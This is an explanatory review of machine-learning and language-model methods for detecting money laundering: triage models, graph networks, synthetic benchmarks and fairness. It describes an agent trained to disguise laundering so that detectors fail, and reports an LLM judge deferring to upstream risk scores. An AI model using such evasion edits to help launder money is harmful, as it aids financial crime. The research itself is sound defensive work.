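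US data up to 2004 fit the model. Fines and restitution increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual SAR filings by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. But this only compares national trends, and the 2001 attacks changed the priorities of both investigators and banks. Prosecutions, like follow-up inquiries, are also an incomplete measure of the value of reports.

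*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides contrary evidence from Italy, comparing changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some form of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the US trends, but it does not refute the model, because Takáts also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting. The Italian banks may have been below the point at which more pressure does harm.

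Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) write in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* that excessive reporting led the US and Europe to move from fixed reporting rules to a risk-based approach, which leaves more to a bank's judgement.

### What false alarms cost, and who pays

The most visible effect of false alarms is the time analysts spend on them. Guéneau and colleagues cite estimates that 95% to 98% of alerts from rules are false. At 20 minutes each, the 16 million alerts that 19 US banks reviewed in 2017 would have taken over 5 million hours. False alarms can also lead to missed cases. Nahimana and Gaba note that when rules produce more alerts than a team can handle, analysts have to pick cases arbitrarily and may never review a correct alert.

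A false alarm can harm the customer more than the bank. Nahimana and Gaba list unnecessary account restrictions among the harms, and argue that a score should never restrict an account without human review. A customer whose account is frozen may be unable to pay rent or wages, and can't easily correct a misunderstanding because the bank must not disclose the alert. A €50 review cost doesn't include these harms. If one false alarm in ten led to a freeze that cost the customer €2,000, the average false alarm would cost €250, and the cut-off would rise from 0.5% to 2.4%.

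False alarms affect some groups more than others. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, give the example of international students, who often have new accounts and receive payments from abroad. Both are recognised warning signs, so a system can flag these students often even if they do nothing wrong.

A July 2026 study tested whether models flagged transactions because of the sender's country itself or because of behaviour associated with it. The study used about 5 million simulated transactions, of which 5,177 were laundering. It also measured how often, and in what amounts, each account made payments. The data had no customer information, so the study assigned countries from bank names and currencies. The country results are therefore only illustrations and are not evidence about real countries.

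Multerer and colleagues then asked how each model's flags would change if the sender's country were different, with the United States as the baseline. The direct effect is the change when the country differs but behaviour stays the same. The indirect effect is the change caused by the country's effect on behaviour. An effect of 0.5 means an increase equal to half the model's baseline flagging rate.

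| Model | F1 without and with the added features | Direct effects across 21 countries | Median indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.15 → 0.19 | −0.53 to 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Graph network (GIN) | 0.20 → 0.42 | −0.79 to 5.90 | −0.14 |
| Graph network (PNA) | 0.56 → 0.58 | −0.14 to 0.46 | −0.15 |

The GIN model gained most from the added features and also had the strongest direct dependence on country. Multerer and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But the most accurate model, PNA, depended very little on country, so a bank would not have had to choose between accuracy and fairness here. Three models tested on one dataset cannot establish a general pattern.

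The largest direct effect, 5.90, is for a country where 0.45% of the simulated transactions were laundering, compared with about 0.1% overall. This effect reflects a real difference in the data, but the model would still raise more alerts on honest senders from that country. Indirect effects can also burden honest customers. With gradient boosting, behaviour associated with the typical country raised the flagging rate by about half.

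Removing a sensitive feature may not reduce bias. Kamalaruban (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, found on synthetic fraud data that leaving out gender did not help, probably because other features carried the same information. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a money-mule detection system that excludes gender and ethnicity but uses age, country of domicile and the geography of transactions. Its developers acknowledge that these can act as proxies and call for regular review.

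Kamalaruban also found significant bias on some measures only after adjusting for the rarity of fraud. For example, if a system flags 0.2% of honest customers in one group and 0.1% in another, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but honest customers in the first group are twice as likely to be flagged.

The choice of performance measure can shift errors between groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking most improved PR-AUC. The ranking improved for the first group but, in the more realistic version of the experiment, got worse for the second. Choosing changes by ROC-AUC instead improved the ranking for both groups. On four real datasets, none about laundering, they found the same tendency where the share of positive cases differed greatly between groups, and mixed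 results where it did not.

Nahimana and Gaba recommend that providers compare error rates across regions, customer types and levels of identity checks. Providers can do this for false alarms, since even a small group has many honest customers. Miss rates are much harder to compare because a small group has few known launderers. If 0.1% of a group of 5,000 customers are launderers, the group contains about five, and the bank may know of only two or three.

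## How well do learned models perform on real bank data?

A learned model can help a bank by removing false alarms from the alerts its rules already raise, by leading to more SARs, or by finding laundering that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A model can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. For example, a triage model can halve analysts' workload without finding any new launderers, and a bank can double its SARs by reporting honest customers. With real data, a bank can count false alarms and SARs, but it can rarely tell whether a model finds more laundering.

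### Removing false alarms from existing alerts

*Machine learning methods in Anti-Money Laundering* (Malkovski, 2025) tested a triage model at LHV Bank, which processes payments for more than 200 financial firms. The data covered 18 months and contained 14,522 alerts raised by rules, of which analysts had marked 557 (3.8%) as true. Malkovski set aside a fifth of the alerts for testing, including 98 true ones, and trained a gradient-boosting model on the rest, together with 1,000 artificial true alerts that a neural network had generated from real ones. The model closed an alert only if it rated it very likely to be false. This removed about 40% (roughly 1,100) of the false alarms in the test, but also wrongly closed 4 of the 98 true alerts.

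Four in 98 is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%. The error rate on new alerts could be higher still. Malkovski adjusted the threshold after seeing the test results, and trained the generator on all 557 true alerts, so some of the artificial examples were based on alerts in the test. The thesis does not describe a split by date, and a three-month trial on new alerts had not yet taken place. All the alerts concerned single transactions, such as payments to high-risk countries, because Malkovski left out the harder alerts about patterns that develop over time.

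Analysts had marked the four wrongly closed alerts as true because they could not get enough information to rule out a problem. Malkovski suggests that these may have been false alarms, but a bank has to report a case when it cannot remove the suspicion, so closing them would still have been a mistake.

Earlier work on triage includes Jensen and Iosifidis's 2023 study of alerts at Denmark's Spar Nord and a 2021 model by Eddin and colleagues. Like the LHV model, the 2021 model could reduce false alarms among existing alerts but could not produce additional SARs.

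### How boosted trees score a customer

A model can find suspicious customers whom the rules missed only if it also scores customers without an alert. Jullum and colleagues, using data from the Norwegian bank DNB, argued in 2020 that such a model should learn from ordinary transactions and unreported alerts as well as reported cases. A model trained only on alerts learns what separates reported alerts from unreported ones, which may be of little use for judging customers who never triggered a rule. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, credits the DNB model with cutting manual reviews by 51% and detecting 80% of suspicious cases. The 80% is a share of the cases DNB knew about, so it does not show that the model found more laundering.

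OCBC, a bank in Singapore, used a similar approach to find money mules. As *Detection, Attribution, Narration* explains, 77% of the bank's 2,176 labelled records were mules, so the developers added unlabelled customers as negative examples until there were five for every mule. They gave the model about 280 features per customer, mostly counts, sums and ratios of payments over the last 7, 30, 90 and 180 days.

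Suppose a customer usually receives €500 a week, but last week received €6,000 and sent nearly all of it on. In simplified form, without the class weights that OCBC also used, gradient boosting works like this:

1. Every customer starts with the same score, one in six, which is the share of mules in the training data. The model adds up evidence in log-odds, where this score is ln(1/5), or −1.6.
2. For each training customer, the model calculates the label minus the score. This error is 0.83 for a mule and −0.17 for a legitimate customer.
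3. A decision tree looks for questions that group customers with similar errors. It might ask whether last week's income was more than five times the usual amount and, if so, whether most of the money left again. A group with many mules gets a positive value, and one with few gets a negative value.
4. The model adds a small fraction of that value, 3% at OCBC, to the log-odds of everyone in the group. It then recalculates the errors and builds the next tree.
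5. To score a new customer, the model adds up the contributions of all the trees. If they come to +3.2, the customer's log-odds rise from −1.6 to 1.6, which is a score of 0.83.

OCBC then recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling and set the threshold at 0.8. If recalibration left this customer's score unchanged, the customer would trigger an alert.

### More confirmed cases at OCBC

OCBC trained the model on data from January 2025 onwards and tested it on four weeks in December, using the eight weeks in between for validation. It also reported a month of live use. OCBC compared the model with a baseline of five rule-based reports, measuring yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mules. The last two columns are calculated from the published alert numbers and yields.

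| System | Alerts per month | Yield | Confirmed mules | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 211 | 61% | about 129 | about 82 |
| Gradient boosting | 302 | 89% | about 269 | about 33 |

The model roughly doubled the number of confirmed money mules and cut false alarms by more than half. OCBC reports a smaller gain of 60% over its existing reviews, perhaps because other reviews would have found some of the same people. These results are fairly good evidence that the bank found more mules, since the model had to find new cases instead of ranking old ones.

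However, alongside each alert the analysts saw the model's score and a written explanation of why the customer looked suspicious, which may have made them more willing to confirm it. Models can also learn to detect mules more easily than many other launderers, because fraud victims complain to the police, and some of OCBC's labels came from police orders to seize funds. Even OCBC's rules had a yield of 61%, while the 19 US banks surveyed in 2018 filed one SAR for every 25 alerts. A similar model may be much worse at detecting laundering by shell companies or corrupt officials.

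The December test gave a recall of 81.6% and a precision of 90.9%, but it included only customers whom analysts had reviewed. Each week the model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and the analysts had time to review about 100. The recall figure therefore doesn't account for mules among the unreviewed cases. Mules were also unusually common among the test cases. If they made up 77%, as in the labelled data, flagging every customer would have given a precision of 77%.

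### Learning from fraud cases at an insurer

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* used claims from 2020 to 2025 at Fremtind, a Norwegian insurer. This dataset had far fewer examples, with only 148 claims that had led to both a refused payout and a SAR. The researchers trained gradient-boosting models on earlier claims and tested them on later ones. They calculated a weighted average of recall when investigators reviewed the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims.

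A model trained only on the laundering cases caught 53% of them. Recall rose to 65% when the researchers also counted about 3,400 fraud cases and unproven fraud investigations as positive examples. It was 58% when they kept laundering and the two fraud categories separate in training. With so few laundering cases, the model seems to have gained more from having many examples of suspicious claims than from learning how laundering differs from fraud.

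Catching 65% would still require many reviews. The dataset had about 850,000 legitimate customers with one claim each, so reviewing 4% of that number would mean about 34,000 reviews to catch about 96 laundering cases, or about 350 per case. Fremtind considers a review rate of 2% to 6% realistic, but it currently investigates only about 0.1% of claims, so these reviews would presumably have to be much quicker than a full investigation.

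The model also outperformed Fremtind's existing rules, by a margin the company does not disclose. But the test measured how many previously reported cases the model ranked highly, so it does not show that Fremtind would file more SARs or find more laundering. According to public court records, none of the reported cases led to a prosecution for money laundering. The clearest potential benefit is speed, because the model scores a claim as soon as the customer registers it, when the insurer can still stop the payout.

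### When does a graph network find more?

Boosted trees use only the features that developers give them, whereas a graph network can learn which information about connected accounts is useful. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026) compared the two approaches in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, using data released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an organisation set up by India's central bank. The data, which they describe as five years of retail banking activity, included 94,063 usable labelled accounts, of which 2,488 (2.6%) were confirmed mules.

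Their network treats each account, transaction, customer, counterparty, branch, address and postal code as a point in a graph, and links points that belong together. It then scores an account in four steps:

1. It collects points up to three links away, leaving out anything recorded after that account's cut-off date.
2. It turns the information about each point into a list of 128 numbers.
3. In each of three rounds, it updates every point's list using its neighbours' lists. For each type of link r, it calculates A_r · h(v) + B_r · (average of h(u) over the neighbours u), where h(v) is the point's current list and A_r and B_r are tables of weights learned in training. It adds up the results for all types of link, rescales them and sets negative numbers to zero.
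4. A final layer converts the account's list into a probability that the account is a mule.

After one round, the account's list reflects its own payments and address. After two, it also reflects other accounts at the same address, and after three, those accounts' activity. An account with ordinary payments can therefore get a high score if it shares an address with several accounts that all receive and forward money in the same week. Training reduces the same kind of error as boosting does, but it adjusts all the weights together instead of adding trees.

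Ahmad and Deodhar compared this network and a more elaborate one, RelGNN, with three boosted-tree models that used 58 features of the account, its customer and its branch. The test set had 14,110 accounts, including 373 mules. The first two columns of results show how many mules each model found with the same number of alerts. The last two use the threshold that gave the best F1 score on separate validation data.

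| Model | Mules in top 100 | Mules in top 500 | Alerts at tuned threshold | Mules at tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 92 | 340 | 405 | 337 |
| RelGNN | 96 | 338 | 371 | 295 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 99 | 281 | 324 | 236 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 98 | 282 | 280 | 222 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 96 | 281 | 327 | 229 |

A bank that could review only 100 accounts would do slightly better with XGBoost. The graph networks performed better further down the ranking, probably because the most obvious mules can be spotted from their own payments, while others look suspicious only because of their connections.

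Ahmad and Deodhar emphasise that their network found 115 more mules than LightGBM, the best tree model by F1. But it also raised 125 more alerts. When each model raises 500 alerts, the gap is 58 mules, or 16% of all the mules in the test. The two graph networks find almost the same number of mules at 500 alerts, so most of the difference between them at the tuned thresholds also comes from where those thresholds were set.

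The test may still overstate the advantage of graphs, because the tree models had no features describing an account's neighbours. Ahmad and Deodhar cite an earlier benchmark, GADBench, in which tree models given simple averages of neighbours' features matched specialised graph models on ten datasets. OCBC's tree model already had 47 network features, such as the number of connected customers with a suspicious transaction report. Setting the graph network to collect fewer neighbours also cut its PR-AUC from 0.815 to 0.746, barely above the best tree model's 0.733.

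Ahmad and Deodhar's choice of cut-off dates is another concern. They ended a mule's history one day before its flag date, but a normal account's one day before its last transaction. The network was given each payment's age at the cut-off, so it may have learned to recognise this difference, which would not exist in live use. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that they chose the dates for normal accounts themselves, and recommend tying these dates to something other than the account's activity. They also divided the data by account rather than by time, so the test does not show how well the models would detect new laundering methods.

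The share of mules in the data was also high. At the tuned threshold, the graph network's precision was 83%. If only 0.1% of accounts were mules, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 15%. Undetected mules count as normal accounts in the data, so the study shows that graphs can find more known mules, but not how many unknown ones they would find.

Johannessen and Jullum had earlier trained a graph network on DNB's customers and their counterparties, where confirmed cases were much rarer. Ahmad and Deodhar point out that the training data included the whole graph except for the test customers' labels. A bank scoring a new customer would not have had that customer's connections when it trained the model.

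### Results that banks announce

HSBC says the system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, with far fewer alerts. The bank measured this itself against its earlier monitoring, so the improvement may reflect the old system's weakness as much as the new system's quality. The UK regulator fined HSBC for monitoring failures up to 2018, although the bank may have fixed them before it made the comparison.

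Such a statement doesn't show recall, the share of launderers the bank catches. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old system raised 10,000 alerts, of which 400 were worth reporting, and the new one raises 4,000, of which 1,200 are. The bank now finds three times as many suspicious cases, and precision has risen from 4% to 30%. Assume also that each reported case was a different launderer. Recall then rose from 20% to 60% if the bank had 2,000 launderers among its customers, but only from 0.4% to 1.2% if it had 100,000. HSBC could calculate its recall only if it knew how many launderers both systems had missed.

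If a new system really catches four times as many launderers among the same customers, the old one caught at most a quarter of those launderers. But "suspicious activity" is not confirmed laundering, and the number of suspicious cases can also rise because analysts escalate cases more readily.

### Can language-model agents review alerts?

Language-model agents can look up transactions, consult a bank's policies and recommend whether to close an alert. It is still unclear how often they wrongly close real bank alerts. None of the tests described here measured this error at a bank; they used synthetic alerts, cryptocurrency data or a few confirmed cases.

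Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system that dismisses, monitors or escalates synthetic alerts. It must cite evidence for each decision. A further check tests whether the decision and explanation change accordingly when a key fact, such as a link to a risky counterparty, is altered. The system's F1 score for escalation was 0.62, which does not show how the errors divide between wrongly closed alerts and needless escalations. If precision and recall were equal, the system would have failed to escalate 38% of the alerts that deserved it.

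An agent is most useful as a safeguard if it can disagree with the model that raised or scored the alert. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, found little sign of such disagreement in a system that monitors Bitcoin transactions. There, one agent gathers evidence, another looks up regulations and a language model gives a verdict, which a separate component checks against the cited regulations. A fixed rule can also flag a transaction by itself if a wallet's risk score is high.

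Chaughule and colleagues measured each component's contribution to the flags by switching components off in every possible combination and recording how the chance of a flag changed. They attributed about 94% of the effect to the fixed rule. Most of the judge's own flags were on legitimate transactions, and the checking component cancelled most of them. When the researchers changed the risk score but kept the evidence the same, the judge's verdict tended to follow the score with all four language models they tested.

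A judge like this would probably approve closing a launderer's alert if an earlier model had given it a low score. Hiding the score did not solve the problem, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it. However, the transactions had only anonymous numerical features, and stronger language models decided correctly when the facts were explicit. A bank's alerts contain names, occupations and payment descriptions, which may give an agent more evidence to use.

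Chaughule and colleagues also examined RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious Ethereum addresses are. They tested it on 20 addresses linked to the theft from the crypto exchange Bybit and 20 that were presumably harmless. Running the same input again changed the grade for 21 of the 40. The final label rarely changed, because the software converts every grade into the same "suspicious" label. This test used a small language model instead of the one RiskTagger's developers chose, so the original system may be more consistent.

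Agents have done better at tracing stolen money when they know where to start. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency incidents and let them search for the rest. With GPT-6 Astra, an average of 81% of the transfers the agent reported were correct, and its searches turned up 85% of the relevant transfers. The cases varied widely in difficulty. Only 0.7% of all transfers were relevant in one case, but 90% were in another, where an agent could have reported every transfer and been right 90% of the time. Because every case began with a confirmed incident, the agents never had to decide whether a suspicion was justified.

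*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes language-model agents that help draft suspicious activity reports (SARs), and the bank OCBC uses a language model to explain its alerts to analysts. OCBC compared three models on 20 alerts about confirmed money mules, and independent evaluators gave the one it chose 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The most common errors across the three included exaggerating a feature's contribution to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. Since all 20 customers were mules, the test could not show whether the model would write an equally convincing explanation for an alert on an honest customer.

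## Why do results differ from one dataset to another?

Outsiders can rarely repeat a bank's test, because banks keep their customers' payments confidential. The Indian money-mule data that Ahmad and Deodhar used are an exception. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues wrote in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (2023) that no real public data existed for comparing these methods in banks. Laramee has since released seven years of real, anonymised retail bank transactions in *Bank Transactions Dataset* (2026), but mainly for research on visual analysis.

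Most researchers therefore use simulated payments, which also come with complete labels. But the results depend heavily on the simulation. One type of graph network has a PR-AUC of 0.995 on one public dataset and 0.346 on another.

### How a simulator produces payments

The simulator described in *AMLgentex* works roughly as follows:

1. It creates a network of accounts in which most have few connections and a small number have many.
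2. It fits ordinary patterns into this network, such as one account regularly paying several others. It then inserts laundering patterns, adding new connections where necessary. Accounts that have already laundered money can be chosen again.
3. It gives each account an income based on Swedish salary statistics. An account is more likely to spend when its balance is above its recent average.
4. It draws an amount for each transfer. In the published dataset, ordinary transfers are set to average 637 kronor and laundering transfers 799, with considerable overlap.
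5. It labels every transfer that belongs to a laundering pattern.

IBM's AMLworld simulates more of the economy. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which people and companies earn money, spend it and own companies, and some of them commit crimes such as smuggling. AMLworld traces the criminal money and labels each payment that moves it as laundering. If A pays B $100 of criminal money, B passes $50 of it to C and C passes $25 to D, all three payments get the label.

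This rule makes some laundering almost impossible to recognise. In the largest low-illicit version of AMLworld, only 19,461 of the 100,604 laundering transactions belong to one of eight planted patterns. The others include payments for wages and supplies made with criminal money. If a model overlooks one of these wage payments, it has missed a case of laundering, even if the payment looks exactly like an honest one.

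Developers also choose how difficult their data should be, so a model's score partly reflects that choice. The AMLgentex team looked for settings at which about 98% of a decision tree's alerts would be false, because banks report similar figures for their rules. In *Tide*, Van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu (2026) tested models on trial data and then adjusted their simulator. They could disguise the laundering better if PR-AUC rose above 0.90, or make it more obvious if models did little better than chance.

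### The main public datasets

Some of these datasets come from sources other than simulated criminals. Jensen and colleagues built SynthAML by fitting a statistical model to 20,000 real alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord and using the model to generate artificial alerts. Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues based the patterns in SAML-D (*Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering*) on earlier research and interviews with eight specialists. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) started from laundering patterns they describe as real and trained an AI agent to disguise them.

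| Dataset | Size | Label applies to | Illicit share | Laundering typologies | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld, high-illicit | 5, 32 or 180 million transactions | Transactions | 0.10–0.12% | 8, plus laundering outside these patterns | IBM, simulated economy |
| AMLworld, low-illicit | 7, 31 or 176 million transactions | Transactions | 0.05–0.06% | Same as above | IBM, simulated economy |
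| SAML-D | 9.4 million transactions | Transactions | 0.12% | 17 | Bournemouth University, literature and interviews |
| SynthAML | 20,000 alerts, over 16 million transactions | Alerts | 17% | Not specified | Statistical model of Spar Nord's alerts |
| AMLgentex | 100,000 accounts at 12 banks | Accounts and transactions | 1.85% of accounts, 0.28% of transactions | Fans, cycles and other network patterns | AI Sweden, Handelsbanken and Swedbank |
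| Tide | 7.6 million transactions in each of two versions | Transactions | 0.10% or 0.19% | 5 | University of Amsterdam and partners, regulators' reports and literature |
| TransXion | 3.0 million transactions | Transactions | 0.15% | No fixed set | Fudan University and partners, edited laundering patterns |

A high score means different things in different rows. In SynthAML, a positive label means that the bank, Spar Nord, reported the alert, so a perfect model would reproduce its analysts' decisions, including their mistakes. The 17% depends on how Jensen and colleagues sampled and generated the data, and is not the bank's reporting rate. In AMLgentex, the illicit share is more than six times as high for accounts as for transactions, so the PR-AUC of a random ranking is also more than six times as high for accounts.

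### The same models on four datasets

Chen and colleagues trained several models on TransXion, AMLworld, SAML-D and AMLSim, an older IBM simulator. The table gives results for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and PNA+EU, a graph network that combines several statistics about neighbouring accounts and updates its description of each payment.

| Dataset | XGBoost, F1 | PNA+EU, F1 | PNA+EU, PR-AUC | PNA+EU, ROC-AUC |
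|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 91.7% | 70.1% | 0.597 | 0.941 |
| AMLworld | 40.5% | 70.9% | 0.672 | 0.985 |
| SAML-D | 18.7% | 97.7% | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| TransXion | 23.8% | 46.7% | 0.346 | 0.968 |

A researcher who used only AMLSim would choose XGBoost, and one who used only SAML-D would choose the graph network. Prevalence cannot explain the graph network's low score on TransXion, where laundering is more common than in AMLworld or SAML-D. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 90% on its own simulated data, where prevalence is about 0.16%, almost the same as in TransXion. It used a different detector, but the comparison also suggests that the laundering patterns planted in the data matter a great deal.

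XGBoost received only the details of each transaction and nothing about neighbouring accounts. It scored 91.7% on AMLSim, so most of the laundering in that dataset could be detected from individual transactions. In SAML-D, most of it seems to have been detectable from the connections between accounts. On an average day, the largest connected group in SAML-D contains only 0.09% of active accounts, compared with 38% in AMLworld and 89% in TransXion. A laundering scheme that links many accounts may stand out in such a fragmented network, although Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

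The choice of measure also affects which dataset looks harder. The graph network scored higher on TransXion than on AMLSim by ROC-AUC, but much lower by PR-AUC. ROC-AUC is much less sensitive to false alarms than PR-AUC.

Some of the differences may come from poorly trained models. LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, had a ROC-AUC of 0.41 on TransXion, worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores. XGBoost reached 0.79 with the same information. Better tuning might have removed much of this gap, though Chen and colleagues treat LightGBM's poor result as evidence that TransXion is hard.

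### Different results from the same file

Even on identical data, published scores vary widely. The smallest high-illicit AMLworld file contains 5,078,345 transactions, 5,177 of them laundering. Three research groups tested gradient boosting on it:

| Study | Information given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Basic transaction details | 11.1% |
| Multerer and colleagues | Transaction details | 15% |
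| Multerer and colleagues | Also the frequency and amounts of each account's payments | 19% |
| Ye and colleagues | Also counts of laundering patterns | 46.6% |
| Altman and colleagues, XGBoost | Also patterns and account statistics | 63.2% |

Better features explain much of the range, but perhaps not the whole gap between 46.6% and 63.2%, because both models used information about patterns and both studies tested on the last 20% of transactions. Altman and colleagues also tuned their models extensively, starting with 1,000 random combinations of settings for the small datasets but only 16 for the largest ones. This may be partly why XGBoost scored 65.7% on the medium high-illicit dataset but only 42.7% on the largest, with large differences between runs.

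Results also depend on the choice of test period. The last 20% of this file contains 1,797 of the 5,177 laundering transactions, so laundering makes up 0.18% of transactions in the test period and 0.08% before it. A random split would make the rate about 0.10% in both parts. It would also divide schemes between the two parts, so the model could train on some of a scheme's payments and be tested on the rest.

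### Why PR-AUC depends on prevalence

Precision rises with prevalence even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. With a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, precision is 33% at a prevalence of 0.05%, 50% at 0.10%, 66% at 0.19% and 99.5% at 17%. The same happens at every other threshold, so the whole precision-recall curve moves up and PR-AUC increases.

Dividing PR-AUC by prevalence shows how many times better a model is than a random ranking, but this ratio, known as lift, has the opposite problem because its maximum falls as prevalence rises. In Tide, the best model's PR-AUC was 0.781 at a prevalence of 0.10% and 0.851 at 0.19%, while lift fell from 749 to 453. A perfect model's lift would also have fallen, from 960 to about 532.

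To compare results more fairly, researchers can use the recall and false-alarm rate at each threshold to recalculate precision at the same prevalence for every dataset, ideally the prevalence at the bank where they want to use the model. This removes the arithmetic effect of prevalence, but not the effect of having fewer laundering cases to learn from.

AMLworld allows an estimate of both effects. The F1 score of the graph network PNA falls from 59.7% on the medium high-illicit dataset to 27.7% on the medium low-illicit one, a drop of 32 percentage points. If recall and the false-alarm rate had stayed the same, the lower prevalence would have reduced F1 by only about 7 points. PNA scored 36.6% on the low-illicit data when Altman and colleagues trained it on the high-illicit data instead, so training on fewer cases may account for another 9 points. Much of the rest could come from the laundering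 patterns, which are spread over a longer time in the low-illicit data. These estimates are rough because the effects overlap.

### Removing giveaway signals

If only criminals in a simulation deposit cash, a model can reach a perfect score by flagging every cash deposit. Van den Beukel and colleagues tried to remove such clues from their simulation, Tide. Its criminals also make everyday payments, at the same rate as honest customers. Some honest customers make rapid bursts of payments, pass money along a chain of accounts or deposit amounts just under $10,000. Tide draws the amounts of criminals' everyday payments and most honest payments from the same distributions, so an unusual amount is less of a clue.

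Gradient boosting still did very well. These are the PR-AUC scores over five training runs, with standard deviations:

| Model | 0.10% illicit | 0.19% illicit |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.781 ± 0.036 | 0.705 ± 0.279 |
| XGBoost | 0.720 ± 0.005 | 0.851 ± 0.005 |
| GIN (graph network) | 0.699 ± 0.066 | 0.711 ± 0.087 |
| PNA (graph network) | 0.692 ± 0.000 | 0.756 ± 0.059 |

Van den Beukel and colleagues conclude that the best model depends on prevalence, because LightGBM came first at 0.10% and XGBoost at 0.19%. The evidence for this is weak. LightGBM's results at 0.19% vary so much that a single failed run could explain its lower average. For example, four runs at 0.83 and one at 0.21 would give nearly the reported average and standard deviation. The lower-prevalence dataset also has only 90 planted schemes. If they are spread evenly over the year, the last fifth of the year contains about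 18, so detecting or missing one large scheme could change the ranking.

Adding the network features that Altman and colleagues used for AMLworld made gradient boosting worse on Tide. XGBoost's PR-AUC at 0.10% fell from 0.720 to 0.355. Van den Beukel and colleagues suggest that these general features do not match Tide's patterns. But a well-tuned model should mostly ignore useless features, so overfitting may also have contributed to the drop.

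Tide's F1 scores are not comparable with those from AMLworld either, because van den Beukel and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises recall minus the false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 0.10%, this threshold is optimal only if a miss is about 959 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold produces many alerts, and precision was only 2% to 12% for most models.

### Adding customer profiles and disguised laundering

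Chen and colleagues gave each TransXion customer a profile that influences when, how often and how much the customer normally pays. A large transfer may be ordinary for a wholesaler but odd for a student. Their main tests left out these profiles because several of the other datasets have none. The comparison was therefore more equal, but the models lacked information that a bank would have. Adding profiles raised PR-AUC on TransXion by 0.034 for XGBoost and from 0.351 to 0.375 for the PNA network. These gains are modest, so missing profiles explain little of the gap between TransXion and AMLworld for graph networks.

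The disguised laundering seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues trained an agent that can add intermediaries, merge or split accounts, and change the amounts or times of payments. They rewarded it for edits that made an existing detector less accurate. To isolate the effect of these edits, they applied them to AMLworld and kept the surrounding network fixed. PR-AUC fell from 0.638 to 0.512 for the GIN graph network and from 0.376 to 0.328 for XGBoost. Edits by an agent without this training made detection harder for GIN but slightly easier for XGBoost.

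### Incomplete labels and separate banks

Perfect labels and a complete view of the payment network also make simulated tests easier than detecting laundering at a real bank. All the models tested in *AMLgentex* did worse as the share of labelled accounts fell. The simulator can also mislabel accounts, for example by marking some launderers as honest or some of their counterparties as suspicious, but the published experiments tested only missing labels.

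Another AMLgentex experiment compared pooled data with federated learning among the 12 simulated banks. Some schemes involved up to seven banks, so each bank saw only part of them. Most models improved slightly as more banks joined, but pooling the payments worked considerably better, even with labels for only 60% of accounts.

### What happens when behaviour changes?

A model can lose accuracy after deployment even if nobody changes it. Customers may start using instant transfers, so money leaving an account within minutes is no longer unusual. Criminals may switch to smaller payments or recruit new money mules. Jensen and colleagues point out that a bank can also change how it defines a cash or international payment, which alters the model's inputs even though customers behave as before.

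AMLgentex includes a test of such drift. In the first eight weeks, simulated launderers used fan-in, fan-out and bipartite patterns, in which one group of accounts pays another. They then switched to more complex patterns, such as scatter-gather. The researchers trained models on the first eight weeks and tested them on eight-week periods that started progressively later.

Performance first declined as the test period moved away from the training period. It recovered when the two periods overlapped by about half, then fell again. The recovery occurred because scatter-gather begins with a fan-out and gather-scatter begins with a fan-in, patterns the models had already learned. A bank could see a similar recovery and wrongly conclude that its model had adapted. However, the launderers in AMLgentex switched patterns at a fixed time, not in response to being caught.

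Chen and colleagues' editing agent behaves more like a criminal who learns from detection. When they trained it to evade a gradient-boosting detector on AMLworld, the PR-AUC of the GIN fell from 0.638 to 0.430. Edits developed against one type of model also worked against another, so a bank may gain less protection than it expects from running two different models. But the agent received feedback on how well each edit worked, whereas a real launderer usually sees only whether a payment goes through or the bank closes the account.

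A model can fail badly on data where laundering is rarer and schemes take longer, as in Altman and colleagues' low-illicit datasets. XGBoost and PNA both had an F1 score of 0% on the small low-illicit dataset after training on the small high-illicit one. This could mean that the models ranked launderers badly, or only that the threshold was too high for the new data. After brief further training on the low-illicit data, PNA's score rose to 27.4%, compared with 16.5% when it was trained on that data alone.

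Banks can retrain their models regularly, but the new labels arrive late and miss the same kinds of cases as the old ones. Jensen and colleagues also mention active learning, in which the bank selects for review the cases whose labels would improve the model most.

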